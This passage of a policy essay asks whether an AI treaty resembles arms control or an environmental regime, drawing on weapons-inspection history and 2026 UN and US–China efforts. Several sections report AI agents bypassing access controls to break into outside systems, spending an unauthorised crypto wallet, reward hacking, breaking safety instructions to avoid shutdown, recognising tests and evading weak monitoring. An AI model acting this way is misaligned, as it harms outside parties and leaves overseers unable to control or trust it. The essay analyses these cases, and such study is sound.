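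Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it believed the programmes continued. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents plan coups. Inspections thorough enough to show that the programmes had stopped might therefore have helped to overthrow him.

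The account explains Iraq's behaviour well. Its claim that safer inspections would have prevented the war is less certain, because a government that wants to remove another country's leader may not be satisfied if he disarms.

The same conflict affected the chemical and biological treaties. Coe and Vaynman report that American agencies disagreed in 1984 over how much access to military sites a chemical treaty should give inspectors. The Defense Department wanted unimpeded access, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies feared that inspectors would learn secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In 1991 the United States rejected stronger monitoring of the biological treaty, and historians they quote say it did so primarily to protect its biodefence programme. The chemical treaty lets an inspected state cover equipment during an inspection, which looks like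 a direct response to this problem.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but safer inspections might have prevented a much smaller share of the spending. There is good support for their more modest conclusion that governments often want a treaty and understand the weapon well enough, but still fail because they cannot check each other safely. An agreed report on harm would not make those checks safer.

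### The treaties nobody signed

A list of signed treaties can mislead readers about whether agreed risk assessments matter, even if every history on it is accurate, because it leaves out the negotiations that failed. In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, 20 begin with an agreed risk assessment and 8 of those succeed, while 12 of the other 80 succeed. The success rate is 40 per cent with an assessment and 15 per cent without one. A historian who looked only at the 20 signed treaties would find that 12 came about without an assessment, and might conclude that assessments hardly matter.

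Governments have signed weapons treaties without an agreed risk assessment, so an assessment is not always necessary. Estimating how much one improves the odds of a treaty would also require data on negotiations that failed, and governments concluded all 128 of the agreements that Tefera and colleagues examined.

The failed negotiations that historians have studied give some evidence that treaties do not depend on an agreed risk assessment. Governments could not agree on limits to armies and aircraft in the 1930s, a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, a missile freeze in 1964 or inspections for the biological weapons treaty in 2001. Inspection was a major obstacle each time, while disagreement about the weapons' harm was not. Scientific disputes, notably over underground tests and yellow rain, did delay some talks, but they concerned whether a country could cheat or had cheated.

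That evidence also has a gap, because historians study negotiations that left records. A government that doubts a weapon is dangerous, or values it too highly, may never start talking, and nobody knows how many talks never began because officials disagreed about the harm. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) uses research on why adversaries negotiate at all to examine the collapse of Cold War arms control, and treats the design of enforceable terms as a later problem.

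Weapons also differ in how much governments want to keep them. The foreword from the National Institute for Public Policy mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. If it is right, the signed treaties mostly cover weapons that governments could spare. This fits biological weapons and blinding lasers quite well. It fits the INF Treaty less well, since the Soviet Union gave up a large force built at great expense. The warning is still reasonable, because governments' willingness to give up weapons they did not value is weak evidence of how they would treat one they did.

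### Do such treaties last?

Governments may be able to sign a treaty without agreed facts, only to find that it is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention is an example. The Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that defectors exposed the programme. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, also built biological weapons. UN inspectors, working under a separate mandate, uncovered them only after the Gulf War, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

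The biological treaty had a unanimous risk assessment but lacked inspections. The chemical treaty drew on the same UN report, but it has an inspectorate and has worked better. This comparison suggests that a treaty's strength depends more on verification than on agreement about harm.

Inspection also has limits, because it makes cheating harder to hide but cannot make a government want to comply. Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Chemical weapons inspectors did not stop Syria from using gas. Russia halted New START inspections in 2022 and later suspended its participation in the treaty, but both governments said they would still keep to its numerical limits.

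An honest joint study of the military value of biological weapons might have helped the Biological Weapons Convention in one way. It could have revealed, before anyone signed, that Soviet officials valued these weapons more than American officials did. But a government planning to cheat would have had a strong reason to mislead the study, so the study probably would have missed this difference when finding it mattered most.

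### Which reasons survive

Uncertainty about the rival explains more than any of the other reasons. It fits both failed and successful negotiations, and officials wrote about it at the time. The explanation must also include the weapon's military utility, because a government will tolerate considerable uncertainty about a weapon it considers useless.

Secrecy matters as well, mainly because it makes inspection dangerous. It did not stop experts from rival countries from agreeing on reports about harm. The small number of states and the trigger events are the weakest general explanations. Two governments can draft a text faster than a hundred, and a crisis can get leaders to meet, but neither helps much if governments are afraid to let inspectors in.

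Any explanation must include the fact that the harm was intended and well known, although this persuaded nobody to sign. Governments could concentrate on the risk of cheating because they already agreed roughly on what the weapons would do, and they did not need to agree whether an attack would kill one million people or three million. If one government had thought a weapon catastrophic and its rival had thought it harmless, they could not have agreed on the value of restraint, and a better way to detect cheating would not have resolved that disagreement.

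## Whether AI resembles a weapon or an environmental hazard

Governments that argued about gas and missiles had a shared idea of what those weapons did, but they may not have one for AI. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis says he thinks an agreement first needs a shared perception of the threat, and he sees little sign of one. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, while Russia's thinking is unclear.

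Part of the trouble is that people use "AI risk" for at least four dangers:

1. States use AI in war, either in weapons or in the systems that advise commanders.
2. Small groups use it to do harm that used to take experts, such as breaking into networks or making a dangerous virus.
3. Developers lose control of a system, which then acts against their intentions.
4. One state gets so far ahead in AI that its rivals can no longer resist it.

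AI could be a security technology with respect to some of these dangers and not others. A treaty would work like an arms agreement or not depending on whether anyone has shown the harm, whether a state that held back would lose ground to its rivals, and whether other governments could tell that it was holding back. With missiles, everyone knew the harm, a state that held back risked falling behind its rivals, and governments could do much of the checking by satellite. Scientists were still arguing about the harm from CFCs when governments signed, and a country that cut production risked losing some sales without endangering its security.

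| Danger | Has anyone shown the harm? | Would restraint cost a state relative to its rivals? | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use by states | Partly. The weapons' effects are known, but what AI adds is less clear | Yes, a great deal | Hardly at all |
| Misuse by small groups | Yes for hacking ability. For biology, the best trial found a small and uncertain effect | Not much | Partly. Outsiders can test models on sale but can't follow downloaded copies |
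| Loss of control | Yes on a small scale, no for a catastrophe | It depends on how likely the government thinks the danger is | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but what runs in them is not |
| A decisive lead | No, and rivals would not agree that it was a harm | Yes, by definition | Poorly. The research happens inside companies |

### Where AI looks like a weapon

Governments treat AI as a security technology, most clearly when they try to keep it from each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A government that saw AI purely as a shared hazard would have little reason to worry about which country was ahead.

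Several of the proposals that Hatz reviews go further and treat advanced chips much as nuclear inspectors treat enriched uranium, as an ingredient scarce enough to control. Under "Chips for Peace", a group of states would regulate their own most advanced systems, share the benefits, and withhold chips from countries that did not join. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" borrows from nuclear deterrence instead. No state would race for dominance, because its rivals could sabotage the data centres it needed.

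Most scholars in Hatz's review don't call the whole competition over AI an arms race, since AI has so many civilian uses, but they accept that an arms race in military AI could take place within it. Fujimoto and Benz describe contractors' software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to find and strike targets, and a Pentagon plan to connect its command systems, including those for nuclear weapons.

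It is harder to establish what AI adds to the danger of war. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which researchers had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of twelve models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now well out of date, and simulated crises are very different from real wars. But generals do not need such studies to know what a missile does, and those who expect AI to help win battles will want it whatever the simulations find.

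Hacking is the best case for comparing AI to a weapon. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A state with such a model can attack its rivals' networks and find the flaws in its own. If it gave up the model and a rival didn't, it would be worse off in both attack and defense.

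A decisive lead in AI is the purest case of a security problem, because the danger is a change in the balance of power. No scientific panel could certify such a lead as a harm to everyone. If the United States got far enough ahead to dictate terms to China, some people in Washington would consider that a success, even though Beijing would consider it a catastrophe.

Lewis argues that "AI is not a weapon" but something that improves existing weapons and may create new ones, so governments should amend the treaties they already have. He also points out that nobody knows what a limit on AI would measure. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states that export missile technology, defines its limits by payload and range. AI has no equally durable threshold because people do not yet understand it well enough. His objection is strong against a treaty on "AI" in general but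 weaker against a treaty on one danger. Amending existing treaties also would not address loss of control, which none of them covers.

### A danger that somebody had to measure

Misuse by small groups fits the weapon comparison less well. No major government gains when an amateur makes a virus, so the United States and China share roughly the same interest the superpowers had in 1968, when they agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The drawbacks of restraint are mostly commercial, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some honest ones, and customers can go elsewhere.

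The size of the danger is hard to guess. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on the question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

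Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those with AI had a lower opinion of AI by the end than near the beginning.

The models may still have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of people without it, though chance could explain the gap. Those with AI also tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling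 of the odds.

AI misuse resembles CFCs more than mustard gas in that its risk has to be established by research. Armies knew that mustard gas injures people without running a controlled trial. In the case of AI, the experts were wrong about how hard the work was and probably wrong about how much AI helped, and only an experiment could have shown this. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing misuse needs an estimate of its probability, and intuition is a poor way to get one.

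The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026 but tested models from mid-2025, and they warned against treating their result as a worst case. They didn't test people with training or ask participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Herzog and colleagues report that several companies have recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That is compatible with the trial, whose upper estimate is a large effect. Lewis adds that germs are easier to make than to use and that AI does little to change this. He may be right about armies, which want predictable weapons, but a group that only wants to cause deaths needs predictability less.

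### Loss of control

The case against comparing AI to a weapon rests mainly on the risk of losing control of it. Unlike the harm from nerve gas, the harm from loss of control would be unintended. If a system escaped its developers, the country that built it could be among the first to suffer. Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. In 1985, ozone loss was also an unintended, shared and disputed problem, and scientific assessment helped governments deal with it.

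The nearest thing to a risk assessment so far comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not want. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the company rated this risk "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic also lists reasons it could be wrong. Its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and they may recognise more often when they are being tested.

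METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

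If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will not stay low as they improve. A climate scientist can be unsure how fast the sea will rise and still trust the tide gauges, but here the reviewers also doubted the tools used to measure the risk. The exercise is also far from a consensus risk assessment, because one company wrote about its own products and three people at an American nonprofit checked the result in what they call a relatively lightweight review.

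### The agents that broke out

Milder cases of misalignment were already happening on other people's computers while evaluators argued about how likely serious misalignment was. These cases involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often using the internet. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agent had also got into four other services.

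By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. In one, a government website blocked an agent's request, and the agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning, but it carried on. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task.

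The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, has a plausible explanation for the Hugging Face breach. Developers train agents with an automated grader that rewards successful work. If an agent cheats and the grader doesn't detect it, the agent still gets the reward, and training makes that kind of cheating more likely. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct.

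The problem is not confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. Those cases are more ambiguous, because the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, then connected it to the internet by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

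These facts could be established without a panel of experts. The Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Some of the data that OpenAI's agents accessed came from American government websites, according to CBS News's *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The harm therefore fell partly on the country responsible for it, as did fallout from American nuclear tests.

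The incidents show that agents built by leading companies sometimes break rules they have recognised, on real systems, and that their developers may not find out for months. Whether agents would do this was still an open question a few years ago. The damage was small compared with what people fear from loss of control, and a stolen data set does not show that an AI system could overpower a government.

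### What has changed since 2023

Writing for Chatham House in June 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis objected that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. They contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which they said had posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on. They feared that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and that rushing to control AI could also do harm.

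This was a fair description of the evidence in 2023, when concern about catastrophe rested largely on arguments about systems nobody had built. Since then, companies have built models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and some of their agents have used hacking skills without permission. A serious loss of control would require both, among other things. There is still no direct evidence of how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe, or whether one is likely. Such evidence may be impossible to get in advance, just as nobody could run a trial of nuclear war.

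The contrast with nuclear weapons is also overstated. After 1945, governments knew for certain only what a single bomb does to a city. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human life, but scientists still dispute the climate effects behind such claims.

How likely loss of control is makes an unusual difference, because it can change which kind of problem a government has. Suppose that building a very capable system would be worth 20 to a state, in power over its rivals, if the system stayed under control, and would cost that state 500 if it didn't. The numbers are invented. If the chance of losing control is 1 per cent, the expected gain is

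0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500 = 14.8,

and the state should build it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the result is 18 − 50, or −32, and the state should stop even if it is certain to win the race. The two sides balance at just under 4 per cent.

A government that believes the lower estimate of the risk of losing control of AI will treat AI as a weapon, and one that believes the higher estimate will treat it as an environmental hazard. A better estimate of that risk could turn AI from something governments want into something none of them want, whereas a better estimate of how deadly poison gas was would have changed little.

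However, a state that expects its rival to build the system anyway faces much of the danger whether or not it stops, so it gains less by stopping alone and may even speed up. Hatz describes a model of technology races, by Stafford and others, in which races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. Agreement about the danger would not remove this problem, though it would give both sides a reason to want a treaty.

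### Hard to tell apart and found everywhere

Even states that want the same limits must be able to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that their ability to do so depends less on whether a technology has civilian uses, since nearly all do, than on how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need close access, and if the technology is widely used, that access will reveal a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty.

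They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era.

| | Narrow use | Use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles. Few obstacles to agreement | Warships. Agreements that avoid close inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel. Agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. Almost no agreements |

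The nuclear case shows how the two features interact. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed on-site inspectors. States could accept them because a nuclear plant is fairly isolated from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not raise concerns about the country's wider defences.

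Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Any sign of whether a system is for military use will probably be deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But many weapons and commercial products will use the same methods, and states will fear that even a limited inspection could expose them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that this would block controls on military AI even if rivals were evenly matched and agreed about the risks.

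Fujimoto and Benz reach a similar view on technical grounds. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements such as neutron counts. Researchers are trying to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Chatham House adds that nuclear materials leave traces that routine inspections can detect, whereas software leaves no such traces.

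This is a strong argument against a verified ban on military AI, but a weaker one against other kinds of treaty. Vaynman and Volpe class biotechnology as a narrow field only up to 1953, so the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention looks like an exception to their pattern. Governments accepted it without inspections, however, because they saw little military value in biological weapons, and few see so little in AI.

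A treaty could also avoid having to distinguish between uses by limiting the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The same limit would apply to a chatbot and a targeting system. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of scarce chips, and even Chatham House, which thinks AI may be impossible to contain, grants that developing it can require supercomputers and heavy investment. Inspecting a data centre would still risk exposing other people's secrets, and the limit would also restrict civilian uses, something states usually try to avoid.

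Vaynman and Volpe instead suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they have. Other governments would watch for the effects of a forbidden act, such as an attack on a power grid, without needing to look inside anyone's models. They acknowledge that nobody could respond until after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but the approach is no use against harm that a government cannot reverse.

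The agent incidents show that people without access to a company's systems can detect some of what its agents do. Outside researchers found attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, on targets that included Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026). Reuters revealed that agents had taken over a German wiki forum (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). But outsiders detected this activity late, and the agents had not been built to hide from a foreign intelligence service.

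Anthropic missed one of its four incidents when it first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work. It then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. A foreign inspector would have to do the same search with less access and less trust.

### Who owns the evidence

Governments built and owned their nuclear weapons, so a president could trade some away. Private companies lead the development of AI. A government can still bind them by law, but it has to learn from them what they have made. Herzog and colleagues observe that the companies usually recognise a serious new risk long before governments or international bodies can respond. Anthropic itself decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, but Herzog and colleagues think the industry has often not imposed such restrictions when a model was commercially valuable.

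Private ownership is not new to treaty-making, since the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both affected private companies. But CFC producers did not control access to the atmosphere, and a British team in Antarctica could discover the ozone hole without asking anyone's permission. Much of the evidence about AI, by contrast, is in company records.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because those four agreed to take part. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review of misalignment, though it redacted nothing. METR got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying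 the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

That question bears on whether one state could gain a decisive lead, since a country whose AI systems improve themselves might pull away quickly. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see those conclusions, but not most of the evidence behind METR's wider assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. To believe the conclusions, a Chinese official would have to trust an American nonprofit's account of what an American company had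 allowed it to see.

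## Whether an AI agreement should wait for agreed science

A Chinese official who distrusts an American nonprofit might still trust a panel that includes Chinese scientists. The United Nations now has such a panel, and another international group has published two major reports on AI safety. The American and Chinese presidents have also reached some understandings about AI. None of these efforts has yet produced a binding limit on what either country may build.

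### What the scientists have produced

Governments that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the first of these efforts, the International AI Safety Report. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to make it safer. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say over the text. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

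The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the UN panel a wider membership and a more formal mandate. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or employer. China and the United States have two members each, and Russia has one. Each year the panel must publish a report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new meeting of governments.

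The Trump administration objected to the panel anyway. It said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had not been open about how it chose the members, the Inquirer reported. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, replied that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

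The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that some AI agents already violate their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the results harder to trust. The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage them may lead to catastrophe.

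This is close to a consensus risk assessment. The members reached "broad consensus", though none had to endorse every point. But their summary, like the 1969 UN report on chemical and biological weapons, does not estimate how likely the worst outcomes are. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel's agreement is largely about what nobody can rule out. This gives governments less help in deciding how much to spend on prevention than they had in 1987, when scientists agreed on how CFCs could destroy ozone.

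The UN's scientific panel on AI had only a few months to write its first report. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a mostly favourable Chinese reading, notes that the panel's list of subjects lacking evidence includes chemical and biological misuse and whether existing rules for AI work.

Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities there, according to IISD, an institute that follows UN meetings. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. At the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the UN's plan comes to a negotiation.

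Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers only military AI. This division probably made the panel easier for governments to accept, but it fits the technology badly. A commercial model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to both a bank's security staff and a foreign intelligence service, and nobody has a mandate to assess both uses together.

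### What the leaders have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares this agreement with what the two governments announced after Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. The Chinese account of the meeting added that AI must stay under human control.

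The two governments published different texts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

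Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The details come from his interview, as reported by Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military understanding. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

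None of these understandings is binding, and none of the wording quoted from them cites a scientific assessment. Lonergan classifies the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a conflict by accident. The September measures have no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development.

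The scientists may still have influenced the presidents without getting credit. The Biden–Xi statement came before the first full edition of the safety report, but the September and November understandings came after both groups had published. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to fears of catastrophe. But the American government had already rejected the UN panel's authority, and the summer's news of agents breaking into outside systems gave it a more immediate reason to want an incident channel. The presidents would probably have reached much the same understandings without either scientific report.

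They were also competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between this and the understanding on military decisions. He may be right, since the Cold War superpowers also negotiated while building missiles. But the move suggests that Washington will accept rules on how both sides use AI more readily than rules that might make it lose its lead.

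### The autonomous weapons talks

Diplomats in Geneva have had less success with a larger group of countries. They have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, under the same 1980 convention that produced the protocol on blinding lasers. The convention's members held a review conference in November 2026. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference.

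Members of the convention decide by consensus, so 98 supporters were not enough. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, they agreed only that a group of experts would continue drafting rules until 2028. They did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, and they left the experts to recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

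More agreement among scientists would not make autonomous weapons less attractive to generals. Many generals want these weapons, whereas few wanted blinding lasers. Lonergan lists autonomous manoeuvre and finding targets among the ways AI could transform a country's military power, and armies have been using AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East.

### The case for waiting

Those who want a scientific assessment before a treaty can point out that most governments cannot judge the danger themselves. The UN panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Without a shared report, other governments would have to take the word of one of those two, or of companies with products to sell. Fudan University cites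 a UN count of 118 countries that have taken part in no influential international process on AI. A treaty that asked those countries to accept limits would look fairer if their own scientists had helped to establish the need for them.

A shared assessment might also stop governments from signing a treaty when each has a different danger in mind. Governments worried about engineered viruses, mass unemployment or losing control of their own systems might all favour "limits on AI", but they would disagree as soon as they had to choose which systems to limit. Unlike with poison gas, a higher estimate of the risk of losing control could change whether a government wants the technology at all.

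The panel itself gave the best reply, which it calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time they have it they may be too late. Rapid progress in AI makes this worse. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held, the tasks would become between 2.7 and 5.7 times as long in the ten months between the preliminary report and the New York Dialogue, where governments are due to discuss the next report.

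It is also unclear whether scientists would agree if governments gave them longer. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to reduce them. He expects that a survey today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though he thinks opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. If they converge because of a disaster, the scientific assessment will have come too late to help prevent it.

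The UN does not ask governments to wait for its own process. At the launch of the preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres told them "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

### The case for agreeing now

Those who want an agreement first argue that delay does harm and that governments will decide according to their interests whatever a panel says. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) made the first argument to the Geneva conference, warning that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technology. The presidents' record gives some support to the second. They agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel within a few weeks of taking up the matter, while the UN took almost two years to go from deciding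 to create its panel to producing a preliminary report.

Whether delay costs more than haste depends partly on how easily governments could undo a mistake. Suppose a limit on AI costs 10 a year in lost benefits. If the danger is real, each year without a limit does 200 of damage. Governments think there is an 8 per cent chance that it is real, and a study will settle the question in a year. The numbers are invented. Waiting for the study then costs, on average,

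0.08 × 200 = 16.

If governments could lift the limit as soon as the study cleared AI, acting now would cost only the first year's 10, and they should act. But suppose that a limit, once agreed, would take five years to remove. If the danger turned out not to be real, they would lose 50. If it was real they would want the limit anyway, so acting early would still cost them only the first 10. The average cost of acting now would be

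0.92 × 50 + 0.08 × 10 = 46.8,

and they should wait for the study. An early agreement is therefore much easier to defend if it has a good way out, and the case for one weakens if governments expect it to be permanent.

The obvious weakness of agreeing before the science is settled is how little it has produced. Three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 led to a dialogue, a channel and an understanding that only one side has described in any detail. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as Reuters recalled in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If governments decide according to their interests, they can also reject a treaty on those grounds. Those that sign quickly may accept a weak agreement, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention,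 which had no inspections.

Modest agreements may still be useful. The September understanding came with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should establish regular contact before an emergency. An official warned that a foreign AI agent has got into a power company's network will find the warning easier to believe if he already knows the caller. But a channel for reporting accidents does not limit the systems that cause them, and it may not lead to such limits.

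### Doing both at once

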